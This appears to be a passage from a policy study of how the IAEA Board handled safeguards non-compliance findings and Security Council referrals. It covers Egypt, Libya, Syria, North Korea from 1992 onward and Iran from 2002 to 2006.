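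Romania's leaders had the opposite interest. ElBaradei believed they had asked for an inspection to discredit Ceaușescu further. The two governments' wishes explain the outcomes better than the amounts of material do.

Egypt's case reached the Board three months after South Korea's. Safeguards staff had noticed scientific publications describing work that Egypt had never declared. Its undeclared stock included 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in processing uranium, and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Scientists had also irradiated uranium and thorium in experiments between 1990 and 2003. ElBaradei, himself Egyptian, attributed the problems to sloppiness and poor oversight. Goldschmidt accepts that nothing indicated military involvement or a policy of concealment. But he says that publishing something about an experiment does not remove a state's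 duty to declare it, because otherwise any clandestine programme could use the same excuse.

Libya had gone much further than either, but was not harmed by its referral. It had spent more than a decade developing a way to enrich uranium and had obtained documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in December 2003. According to Findlay, Libya wanted reassurance that no Council member would use the referral to justify military action. The Board therefore reported the case for information only, although it had no power to tell the Council how to respond. In April 2004, the Council's president welcomed Libya's decision and the United States stopped applying one of its sanctions laws to Libya. By January 2008, Libya had a seat on the Council.

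The finding on Syria set a precedent. The Board found that Syria had built a reactor at Dair Alzour without declaring it or supplying its design. According to American information, no nuclear material had yet gone into the reactor, and the finding did not depend on any missing uranium. Definitive proof was unavailable because Syria had razed the site and would not cooperate fully, so the Board acted on what the Director General called the agency's best assessment. One Egyptian inspector who worked on other countries' files disputed that the building was a reactor, but the safeguards department heard him out and overruled him.

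Supporters of the Syrian finding thought it showed that a state could not escape judgement by obstructing an inquiry. Bruno Pellaud, another former head of safeguards, called the decision a new tool for the IAEA but would have asked for a special inspection first. He argued that if Syria had refused one, the referral would have had much more substance.

In an Arms Control Association article, Jenkins identifies a pattern in the five non-compliance findings before Syria. In each case, inspectors reported undeclared work related to producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and evidence that the state had deliberately hidden it. They also at least had grounds to suspect that the state wanted the ability to produce nuclear weapons. He thinks the Board made no such finding against South Korea because it saw no threat to international peace. He believes later events supported that judgement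 but concedes that a formal finding would have been better for the safeguards system.

The Board has no settled procedure for declaring that a state is back in compliance. The United States wanted the Board to make this decision, partly because it feared that ElBaradei might clear Iran too early. In 2008 it arranged a Board resolution on Libya to set a precedent. The resolution supported a return to routine inspections but did not state that Libya was in full compliance. The Board passed no such resolution on Iraq, and the Director General wrote to the Security Council instead.

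### The shrinking majority

Support on the 35-member Board fell from one contested finding to the next, by Findlay's figures:

| Finding | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| North Korea, 1993 | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| Iran, 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| Syria, 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 |

Iraq, then a Board member, cast the only vote against the Iraq resolution. The finding on Syria passed with support from fewer than half of the governors.

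Findlay takes the decline as strong evidence that the Board has become more politicised. But four votes are a small sample, and the cases differed. Iraq had just lost a war, and all five permanent members of the Security Council sponsored the resolution against it. Iran had taken some steps to correct its breaches by 2005, and Jenkins believes this reduced support for the resolution. Only months later, 27 governors voted to report Iran to the Council, so support could recover within a single case.

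Syria's reactor had already been destroyed when the Board voted. Russia argued that a destroyed site could not threaten international peace and security, and that the Council did not need to deal with it. China also voted against the finding. With two permanent members opposed from the start, the Council was unlikely to act, and it had not acted by 2015. Russia tried and failed in 2014 to have the case removed from the Board's agenda.

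### Rules or judgement

Goldschmidt thinks inconsistent decisions weaken the system because each one gives the next offender a precedent. He wants the Board to treat any special report on a single state as a report of non-compliance, unless the report explicitly says otherwise. He also wants the Board to pass retrospective resolutions on South Korea and Egypt and send them to the Council for information only. He thinks Libya's experience shows that such a report need not lead to punishment.

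He wants the consequences for states that do not cooperate to be agreed in advance. The Security Council would adopt two standing resolutions under Chapter VII that named no country. The first would require a state in non-compliance that did not cooperate fully with the IAEA to suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium separation for a time. The second would apply to a state that announced its withdrawal from the NPT after a finding of non-compliance. The announcement would count as a threat to international peace and security, and the state would have to surrender the materials and equipment it had received under its safeguards agreements.

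The main attraction of this plan is that permanent members would vote before they knew which country the measures would affect, and none could later veto them to protect an ally. But the Board would still have to find non-compliance, so the politics could move from the Security Council to the Board.

Goldschmidt also anticipates the objection that the Secretariat might avoid special reports and bury serious breaches in its annual report. He considers the risk low, because the agency would lose its credibility if a breach it had played down turned out to be part of a secret programme.

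Findlay doubts that rules can remove the need for judgement. A Director General who did not want to accuse a state could use Goldschmidt's own exception and write that the report was not a non-compliance report. Findlay also opposes reopening the cases of South Korea and Egypt, which he compares to trying someone twice for the same offence.

Findlay is also sceptical of softer guidelines. Carlson has proposed questions for the Board to ask, such as whether the quantities are significant, whether the breaches form a systematic pattern and whether the state is obstructing inspectors. Findlay considers the questions sound, but he expects an accused state to dispute nearly every term in them. A simple threshold would not help much either, because North and South Korea both failed to declare relatively small amounts of material, and only North Korea's failure turned out to be an early sign of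 a weapons programme. Governors would also still consider whether the accused is an ally and whether the Security Council is likely to act.

Australia proposed in 2004 that non-compliance should mean a breach with possible implications for international peace and security. Findlay objects that this judgement belongs to the Council, which has no fixed definition of a threat to peace. An international commission on disarmament suggested the opposite in 2009, that the IAEA should apply technical criteria and leave politics to the Council. Findlay also rejects this, because the IAEA's governors in Vienna know more about safeguards than Council members in New York.

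In the Arms Control Association article, Jenkins warns that a majority of governors might use a precise definition as an excuse not to report a dangerous case that fell outside it. He prefers something like case law, in which the Board compares each new case with earlier ones and can still allow time for diplomacy. He admits that the weakness of this approach is that the Board does not explain its decisions, so governors can read the South Korean decision as based on the small quantities involved, the country's cooperation or its friendship with the United States.

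The two sides partly agree. Findlay also wants the Board to report every case of non-compliance to the Council, at least for information, even if the state has already corrected the breach. Such reports would make the record more consistent and do little harm to a cooperative state.

Goldschmidt's standing resolutions are harder to defend, because they would penalize an uncooperative state as soon as it was found in non-compliance. In 2003 the Secretariat stopped using the word "non-compliance" just because it could lead to a referral. Governors would have a similar reason to avoid a finding that could trigger mandatory measures.

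## North Korea: a quick referral and a threat to leave the treaty

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993, less than a year after the country's safeguards agreement took effect, and referred the case to the Security Council the same day. Inspectors could not tell whether North Korea had concealed a few grams of plutonium or several kilograms, and the agency has never been able to find out.

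### What North Korea declared

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but it took more than six years. In the meantime it started up a small reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, calls this type of reactor ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium and estimates that it could produce enough for one bomb a year. In 1989 the press reported a long, narrow building nearby that looked like a plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel.

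The IAEA was therefore suspicious from the start. Before the safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, Hans Blix said that the agency would go to the Security Council if North Korea failed to list all its nuclear facilities. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed its right to order special inspections, which go beyond the routine ones. According to Findlay, many observers thought the Board had North Korea partly in mind.

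North Korea submitted its declaration on 4 May 1992, and Blix visited a week later. His hosts showed him the building from the press reports, which they called the Radiochemical Laboratory. They said they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium there in a single operation in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from the reactor. They also described an experiment in the 1970s that yielded a few grams. During the visit, a North Korean official publicly acknowledged for the first time that the country had made plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Says It Made Plutonium*. The declared amount was far below the 8 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its yardstick for a bomb.

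### How the samples contradicted the declaration

Inspectors took samples of the separated plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle purified plutonium. Laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples, and three results did not fit North Korea's account.

One concerned the age of the plutonium. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. Just under 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year. By 1992, plutonium purified in 1989 would contain about three times as much americium, relative to its remaining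 plutonium-241, as plutonium purified in 1991. According to Albright, the wipes pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, although North Korea had declared only one.

The traces of plutonium left in the waste also had a different share of plutonium-240 from the plutonium that North Korea presented. That share grows the longer fuel stays in a reactor, and chemical separation does not change it, so the two should have matched. Blix told the Security Council, in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), that the plutonium and the waste were like "two gloves which don't match". There had to be other plutonium and other waste somewhere.

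The isotopes also implied that the fuel had undergone more irradiation than North Korea said, and so had produced more plutonium.

North Korea replied that waste from the 1970s experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation inside the reactor. It offered few operating records to support these claims. Some American and IAEA officials thought the explanations might account for part of the mismatch, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes.

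The inspectors considered two possibilities. North Korea might have processed extra fuel from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have given it a few tens of grams of plutonium at most. Or it might have taken more fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, which could have given it several kilograms. The inspectors could tell from the samples that another batch existed, but not how large it was.

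The staff argued over the 60-gram gap, and there was a reasonable case for treating it as minor. It was below the 100-gram threshold for a discrepancy and less than 1 per cent of the agency's yardstick for a bomb. But it was large compared with the roughly 100 grams of plutonium that North Korea had declared. A threshold based on weight also works best when inspectors have seen most of the material. Here the isotopes suggested that they had not, which supports Olli Heinonen's view that the Director General needed to know. A holder of AI data that relied on numerical thresholds could face the same difficulty if a company's figures stayed below every threshold but contradicted one another.

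### The search for the waste

Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The inspectors therefore looked for the waste. In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials visit two sites that were not on its list. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other, near the Radiochemical Laboratory, was a building under military control that appeared to have a single storey.

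American satellite photographs then showed the agency that the building had changed. In early images it had two storeys, and two trenches connected it to the laboratory, as if for pipes. In later ones, earth piled around the lower storey had turned it into a basement. Other photographs showed an outdoor site with the pattern of round and square holes typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors. It resembled a site near Baghdad that the agency already knew. Workers had since covered the North Korean site with earth, removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. According to Albright, a US official said the camouflage dated from shortly before the first inspections.

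Blix first asked for an informal "visit" to both sites, because he thought North Korea would find this easier to accept than a special inspection. At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December, the North Korean atomic energy minister did not refuse, but his side said it would not be "normal" to take samples on such a visit. When senior IAEA officials went to Pyongyang in January 1993, the North Koreans objected that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the IAEA officials replied that the agency's own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so it could not ignore what it had learned about the two sites.

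The foreign intelligence was easier to defend because the agency's own measurements had given inspectors a reason to look, and they used the photographs to decide where.

### From special inspection to referral

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites. The agency had never before requested one at an undeclared site. North Korea sent its minister to Vienna for more talks but still refused access.

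The Board met behind closed doors on 22 February and saw the satellite photographs. According to Findlay, this was the first time governors had seen American intelligence at the agency. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. France, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted the Board to order the inspection, while Brazil, China, India and Russia had reservations. On 25 February the Board adopted a resolution without a vote. It invoked paragraph 18 by declaring access to the sites "essential and urgent", but did not accuse North Korea of non-compliance. The Board told Blix to report back within a month, which gave North Korea until about 25 March.

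North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider admitting inspectors during Team Spirit, a joint US-South Korean military exercise. It had declared a "state of semi-war" in response to the exercise. Two days later it announced that it was leaving the NPT, blaming American nuclear threats and saying that the IAEA's staff had abandoned their impartiality. Withdrawal takes effect three months after notice, and Blix answered that the safeguards agreement remained binding until then. On 18 March the Board backed him, again without a vote. The next day he warned North Korea that he would have to report non-compliance at the end of the month if inspectors could not get in.

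On 30 March North Korea offered to talk about the safeguards agreement but ruled out any discussion of special inspections. On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's formal request, the Board found that North Korea had broken the agreement by refusing access, and that the agency therefore could not verify that no plutonium had gone to weapons. The Board did not conclude that North Korea had diverted plutonium. Twenty-eight governors supported the finding, China and Libya voted against it, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained.

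The Security Council first responded on 8 April with a presidential statement that Findlay calls bland. It took another month to agree on resolution 825, which passed on 11 May with 13 votes in favour and China and Pakistan abstaining, as the UN Security Council's *Security council resolution 825 (1993)* (1993) records. The resolution called on North Korea to comply rather than demanding it, because China would not accept stronger wording. It imposed no penalty and asked Blix to keep negotiating.

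On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it for "as long as it considers necessary".

### Cameras and seals

The IAEA took the suspension to mean that the safeguards agreement still applied in full. North Korea claimed a unique status, partly in and partly out of the treaty. It would let inspectors service cameras and seals, to preserve what it called "continuity of safeguards", but not carry out full inspections.

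Inspectors came for maintenance in May 1993 and for a restricted visit in August. When senior agency officials went to Pyongyang in September, the North Koreans demanded that the agency cancel its resolutions and punish the staff responsible, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993). The North Koreans refused to discuss the missing plutonium. In December Blix told the Board that safeguards no longer gave any meaningful assurance even about the plants North Korea had declared.

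North Korea increasingly treated inspections as something to negotiate with Washington. In a document circulated by the UN Security Council (1994), it cited a message from the American negotiator Robert Gallucci as proof that the United States accepted the narrower kind of inspection. The agency objected that its right to inspect could not depend on political talks with another country, but in practice its access often did. North Korea turned inspectors away from parts of the Radiochemical Laboratory in March 1994, but later permitted some of the work as a "special exception" because of developments in its talks with the Americans.

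### The fuel rods

In spring 1994 the agency lost its best remaining chance to reconstruct the history of the Yongbyon reactor. North Korea maintained that nearly all the fuel in the reactor had been there since 1986. If so, the country could not have removed enough fuel earlier to make several kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors could test this claim by measuring a few hundred fuel rods, but only if they knew where each rod had been, because a rod's irradiation depends on its position as well as on how long it has been inside.

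On 12 May North Korea told the IAEA that it had begun to unload the fuel. It let inspectors watch but would not let them select rods and set them aside. It offered to let them take samples later from the storage pond, but there they could not have told which part of the reactor a rod came from. North Korea had said that unloading would take two months, but by 27 May it had removed almost half the fuel, using a machine that Western intelligence had not known about. On 30 May the Security Council urged it to preserve the evidence. Within days Blix reported that the opportunity to do so had gone, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the loss irreversible.

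The fuel was a new danger. Albright estimated that it contained 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 8, enough for four or five bombs if North Korea separated it. The United States broke off its talks and sought UN sanctions, but China and Japan opposed them. On 10 June the IAEA Board cut off its non-medical technical aid to North Korea, worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea left the agency three days later and said inspectors would have nothing more to do there.

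Former US President Jimmy Carter, who feared that sanctions could lead to war, flew to Pyongyang and met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. The inspectors stayed, and on 22 June President Bill Clinton announced that North Korea would freeze its nuclear programme during negotiations with the United States, which would suspend its campaign for sanctions.

### Eight years of the freeze

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to shut down the reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory, halt work on two larger reactors and eventually dismantle them all. In return it would get heavy fuel oil and two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making material for bombs. It had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement before it received the key nuclear components for those reactors.

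The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon throughout the freeze to monitor an agreement it had not negotiated. The inspection the Board had declared urgent in February 1993 was put off for years. Mohamed ElBaradei later objected that this left North Korea in "an automatic state of noncompliance". The agency held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea without progress on the main questions, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). In September 2000 the agency calculated that it would need three to four years to verify the 1992 declaration, but North Korea would not discuss a plan for doing so.

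The freeze still kept North Korea from producing a large amount of plutonium. Albright and Higgins (2000), in *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*, calculated that without it the country's three reactors could have produced between 1,700 and 2,400 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium by 2007, enough for 350 to 500 bombs. They were answering critics in the US Congress who said the light-water reactors would yield more plutonium than the ones they replaced. Their figure is best treated as an upper limit, since it assumes that North Korea would have finished both large reactors by about 2000 and run all three steadily. North Korea would also have had to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. Its plant could separate 60 to 70 kilograms a year in 1994, or about twice that with a second line then under construction, so it would have had to build much more capacity to use all the plutonium.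 Even a small fraction of the total would have been many times what anyone suspected North Korea of hiding in 1992.

### The second referral

In October 2002 the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a way to make a bomb without a plutonium reactor. The consortium supplying the fuel oil stopped deliveries. North Korea announced the end of the freeze on 12 December, began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December.

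On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, citing a threat from the United States. Withdrawal requires three months' notice, but North Korea had suspended its 1993 withdrawal one day before it took effect, and it now treated one more day as sufficient. The Board maintained that the safeguards agreement was still binding. On 12 February it found North Korea "further in non-compliance" and referred it to the Council again, by 31 votes to none, with Cuba and Russia abstaining, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003). China, which had voted against the first referral, did not oppose the second. ElBaradei said that North Korea's "chronic non-compliance" had "backed the agency into a corner", according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003).

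The Council could not agree on what to do. In August 2003 China, Russia and the United States, all permanent members, began talks with North Korea, South Korea and Japan. These Six-Party Talks became the main forum for the problem, and the IAEA was not a party to them. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, more than three and a half years after the second referral.

Within five days, the Council adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions, demanded that North Korea reverse its withdrawal from the NPT and required it to accept safeguards. By then North Korea had a weapon to bargain with. The Council had imposed no penalty when inspectors warned it, and agreed on sanctions only after an explosion that anyone could detect.

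### Sanctions and inspection in 2026

Inspectors returned in July 2007 after the Six-Party Talks produced a new deal to shut down Yongbyon. They monitored the shutdown but did not verify any nuclear material. North Korea began restricting them in 2008 and expelled them in April 2009, just after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch. The last inspectors left on 16 April. Since then the agency has relied on satellite images and published information, and in 2017 it set up a team to prepare for a possible return.

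Without access to North Korea, the IAEA has learned some important information second-hand. North Korea showed visiting American experts a new uranium enrichment plant in November 2010, and the IAEA had to interview one of them, Siegfried Hecker, to learn about it. The Congressional Research Service (2013) put the country's stock of separated plutonium at 30 to 50 kilograms, enough for at least half a dozen weapons. North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests by the end of 2017.

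The Council tightened its sanctions after successive tests, with China and Russia voting in favour. In 2009 it also created a panel of experts to investigate and report violations. This cooperation broke down in May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed new sanctions over missile launches. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while China abstained and the other 13 members voted to renew it. Russia wanted the Council to review the sanctions every year. The panel had been investigating reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for its war in Ukraine.

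The panel closed at the end of April 2024. That October the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team. It can publish evidence but has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. As of 2026 the sanctions still bind every UN member, but the UN has no expert panel to investigate violations and the IAEA has no inspectors in North Korea. A single veto ended the panel's monitoring, although the country that cast it could not have lifted the sanctions alone.

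### Did referral help?

The history supports two rival readings. In the more favourable one, inspectors exposed a hidden programme, the referral made it an international problem, and the threat of sanctions helped produce an eight-year freeze. In the other, the agency demanded more than North Korea would accept and could not enforce the demand, which drove the country to reject inspections and eventually leave the treaty.

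The dates count against the simplest version of the second reading. North Korea refused access to the waste sites in January 1993, before the Board passed any resolution about them, and gave notice of withdrawal 20 days before the referral. If the American official was right about the camouflage, North Korea was hiding evidence before inspections began. In 2003 the Board voted more than six weeks after the inspectors had left.

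But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty only 15 days after the Board demanded access, when a referral was clearly possible. It also left the IAEA three days after the Board cut its aid, citing the cut as the reason. Pressure from the IAEA and the UN seems to have reduced the inspectors' access at several points, even if the formal referral was not the cause.

The favourable reading also gives the referral too much credit. Inspectors found the mismatch through ordinary sampling, months before the Board voted. The freeze came more than a year after the referral, once North Korea had unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs and Carter had intervened. The referral may still have helped, because it put the case before the body that could impose sanctions and gave Clinton a push for sanctions that he could suspend in return for the freeze. But sanctions did not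 have enough votes to pass in June 1994, and North Korea may have known this.

Samples from the two waste sites would help to decide between these readings. If North Korea had separated several kilograms of plutonium before 1992, it already had a weapons programme to protect and would probably have refused inspectors however tactfully they asked. Its refusal would look more like a reaction to the demand itself if it had separated only a few tens of grams. Estimates still differ widely. The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* gives a worst case of 8 to 9 kilograms from the Yongbyon reactor and describes it as still controversial.

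The starting date of the uranium programme matters too. If it began before 1993, North Korea wanted a second route to a bomb regardless of what the Board did. If it began after 1994, the freeze may have diverted some of the effort to places inspectors could not see. North Korean records from March 1993 and June 1994 would be the most direct evidence, since they could show whether the country's leaders were responding to the IAEA, to the American military exercise or to the prospect of a deal with Washington.

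## Iran 2002 to 2015: referral held back as leverage

The Board referred North Korea to the Security Council on the day it found the country in non-compliance, but it held back with Iran. By November 2003 the Director General had reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for years, yet the Board did not refer the case until February 2006. In the meantime, Britain, France and Germany offered not to seek a referral as long as Iran suspended its uranium enrichment and gave inspectors more access than its safeguards agreement required.

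### Natanz and Arak

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. According to Findlay, several governments had briefed the IAEA on possible undeclared work since the early 1990s, but this accusation was specific and public enough for the agency to act on.

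Mohamed ElBaradei first raised the matter privately. In September 2002 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation promised to "clarify everything" and agreed to a visit the next month. Inspectors did not get in until late February 2003, after what ElBaradei called "a long list of excuses". The Iranians then admitted that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant and that Arak would produce heavy water, which some reactors need. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or, if the gas passes through them more times, material for a bomb.

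Iran said it had not yet been obliged to declare Natanz. Its existing arrangement with the agency required notice of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material went in. Other countries had already agreed to report plants as soon as they planned them, and Iran accepted this stricter rule in 2003. Iran's argument had some merit for the plant itself, but it did not cover uranium that Iran had already imported without telling anyone. Inspectors verified that this included uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use.

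In his first written report, in June 2003, ElBaradei listed Iran's failures to declare material, facilities and activities, and called them "a matter of concern". His second, in August, reached no conclusion. He was much tougher in the third, on 10 November, writing that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work, "with resultant breaches of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement. The failures included unreported uranium conversion experiments and missing designs for several plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

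ElBaradei also wrote that the agency had so far found no evidence linking the hidden work to a weapons programme, though it would need time to conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful. Findlay thinks the first remark was unnecessary and suggests that ElBaradei meant "proof" when he wrote "evidence". By the end of 2003, the agency had established that Iran had broken its agreement and hidden the fact, but it had not established why Iran had done so.

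### What the Europeans bought

The United States had wanted a referral since June. John Bolton, then its senior arms control official, wrote in his memoirs that he had little confidence in the Security Council but wanted at least to "check the IAEA/UN box" before doing whatever else was necessary. American forces had invaded Iraq that March, and many governments feared that a referral would be a first step toward war with Iran.

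On 21 October 2003 the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany flew to Tehran. Iran agreed to cooperate fully with the agency, sign the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment and plutonium separation. The ministers replied that if Iran did all this, the Board should be able to resolve "the immediate situation" itself. Goldschmidt explains that both sides took this to mean that the Board would not refer Iran to the Security Council at its November meeting. Iran formally notified the agency of its commitments on 10 November, the day ElBaradei issued his damning report.

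The Board therefore had a reason to avoid the word "non-compliance", which the United States wanted to use as a trigger for referral. On 26 November it adopted ElBaradei's terms, "failures" and "breaches", and promised to meet immediately if further serious failures were found. In his Arms Control Association article, Peter Jenkins, the former British governor, calls this a conscious political decision and says almost all the governors were content with it. The American governor was not content, and read out a statement accusing the agency of dismissing important facts its own investigation had disclosed.

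In return for the delay, the Europeans gained access for inspectors and a pause in enrichment. Iran signed the Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003. Its parliament never ratified the protocol, but Iran acted for more than two years as if it were in force.

The pause was less reliable. Iran had promised to suspend enrichment "as defined by the IAEA", but nobody had asked the IAEA for a definition. ElBaradei gave the Iranians one that barred them from putting gas into centrifuges, and it was stricter than the Europeans knew. Iran still continued some related work. In June 2004 the Board deplored Iran's lack of full and timely cooperation, and Iran resumed making and testing centrifuges.

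That September the Board said it would decide in November whether to take further steps. Findlay quotes a study co-written by Goldschmidt that calls this an implicit threat to find Iran in non-compliance. The day before ElBaradei circulated his November report, Iran signed a second deal, the Paris Agreement. Iran suspended all enrichment-related work, and this time the deal listed the activities covered, including making, importing, assembling, installing, testing and operating centrifuges. Iran agreed on the condition that the Europeans would not support a referral.

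Both deals came just before a Board meeting that could have gone badly for Iran. Its leaders evidently would make concessions to avoid a referral. But they could also see when they had to make them, and Findlay says their mixture of cooperation and obstruction gave the impression that they were "gaming" the system.

The Paris Agreement collapsed within a year. According to Langenbach, the Europeans wanted "objective guarantees" that Iran would not misuse its programme, and urged it to eventually give up enrichment. Iran denied wanting a bomb and cited its right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV of the NPT. The suspension had let both sides postpone this disagreement. In early 2005, ElBaradei tried to protect the talks by having a deputy brief the Board orally. As a result, six months passed without a written report on Iran, for the first time in two years.

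In June 2005 Iranians elected Mahmoud Ahmadinejad as president. In August Iran removed the agency's seals from its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan and resumed making the gas that centrifuges use. The Board urged Iran to stop, and when it did not, the Europeans dropped their opposition to a referral.

### The finding of September 2005

In his report of 2 September 2005, which contained no dramatic discovery, ElBaradei wrote that the agency still could not clarify some important questions after two and a half years of intensive inspections, and that full transparency from Iran was "indispensable and overdue". He also credited Iran with good progress in correcting its past breaches.

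According to Scoop's *U.S. Believes Its Time To Report Iran to SC*, the American ambassador, Gregory Schulte, told the Board it should report Iran because the Statute required it and because nobody could have confidence in Iran's peaceful intentions, given its concealment and its unexplained links to the military. The Europeans drafted a resolution to send the case to the Security Council at once, but they removed the immediate referral after China and Russia objected that the agency could still resolve the case in Vienna.

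The Board adopted the weaker text on 24 September. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards, September 24, 2005* (2005) reproduces it in full. In the resolution's first paragraph, the Board finds that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constitute non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. In the second, it finds that Iran's history of concealment and the resulting lack of confidence have raised questions within the Security Council's competence. In the third, it says that it "will address the timing and content of the report" to the Council, but sets no date.

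The first paragraph relies on ElBaradei's report of November 2003, so the Board had had the evidence for its finding for nearly two years. It acted when Iran broke a voluntary agreement with the Europeans.

Twenty-two governors voted in favour, Venezuela voted against, and 12 abstained, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa. ElBaradei told reporters that the international community was not satisfied with the pace of Iran's cooperation (IAEA, *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statement on Iran*, 2005). Iran's foreign ministry pointed to the split on the Board and blamed "pressure by certain powers" (Iran Watch, *Statement by the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs on IAEA Resolution*, 2005).

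### Four months of waiting

Governments disagree about whether the Board must report every finding, but the Statute sets no deadline for reporting. In every earlier case, the Board had reported within days. Jenkins says the Board used the lack of a deadline to pressure Iran, which could still avoid the Security Council if it returned to the suspension.

The United States and the Europeans also needed Russian and Chinese votes. Russia had offered Iran part-ownership of an enrichment plant on Russian soil, where Iranian uranium could become reactor fuel under Russian control. Kerr writes in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* that Western governments backed the idea largely because they wanted Moscow and Beijing to support a referral later. In November 2005 the Board put off the referral again to give the Russian plan a chance.

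It did so although the evidence had just become more worrying. Iran had shown inspectors more than 60 documents from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. One was a 15-page description of how to cast uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in nuclear weapons. Iran said the network had supplied it without being asked. Iran let inspectors read and seal the document but would not give them a copy.

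On 3 January 2006 Iran told the agency that it would resume enrichment research, and a week later it removed the seals at Natanz and two other sites while inspectors watched. The Europeans said the talks had reached an impasse and called a special Board meeting. On 30 January they and the United States reached a compromise with Russia and China. The Board would have Iran's case reported to the Security Council, but the Council would not act until after the Board's next regular meeting in March.

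### The referral of February 2006

The Board passed the resolution on 4 February by 27 votes to 3, with Cuba, Syria and Venezuela against and 5 abstentions. It asked ElBaradei to tell the Security Council which steps the Board required of Iran, and to send the Council all the agency's reports and resolutions on the case. The Board had urged the same steps in September: suspend enrichment, reconsider the heavy-water reactor, ratify the Additional Protocol, apply it in the meantime and give inspectors extra access to people, documents and sites. Findlay notes that the resolution mentioned neither "non-compliance" nor the relevant article of the Statute. He calls the wording tortuous and thinks it was all that the Board's politics would allow, but he likes the result because it kept the initiative with the agency in Vienna.

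ElBaradei wrote to the Council the same day. In *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006), Annan forwarded ElBaradei's message with more than 200 pages of enclosures, including every written report on Iran since June 2003 and the roll calls of both votes. The newest report, dated 31 January, was a brief by Olli Heinonen, by then head of safeguards. He had asked Iran about alleged and apparently connected studies of uranium conversion, high explosives and the design of a missile's re-entry vehicle. Iran called the allegations baseless and agreed to discuss only the one about uranium conversion.

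The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, called the vote a significant improvement in the international consensus, according to Iran Watch's *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Resolution on Iran* (2006). The Board's membership had changed since September, so the totals alone do not prove this, but comparing the country tally in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) with September's does. Five supporters had left the Board, and five of the new members voted in favour. The five additional votes came from Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had all abstained in September. No governor who stayed on the Board became less supportive.

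### Iran's legal challenge

Iran maintained that the referral "had no legal basis" because the agency's inspectors had never concluded that Iran was non-compliant. In March 2008 its foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, wrote to the UN Secretary-General about the Council's resolutions, in a letter circulated with the IAEA's *Communication dated 26 March 2008 received from the Permanent Mission* (2008).

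Goldschmidt replies that ElBaradei had reported the same thing in other words, as breaches of Iran's "obligation to comply". Article XII.C also supports the Board's position, since it refers to non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred", and the Board had explicitly made that finding in September 2005. The Board had also invoked Article III.B.4, which does not require a breach.

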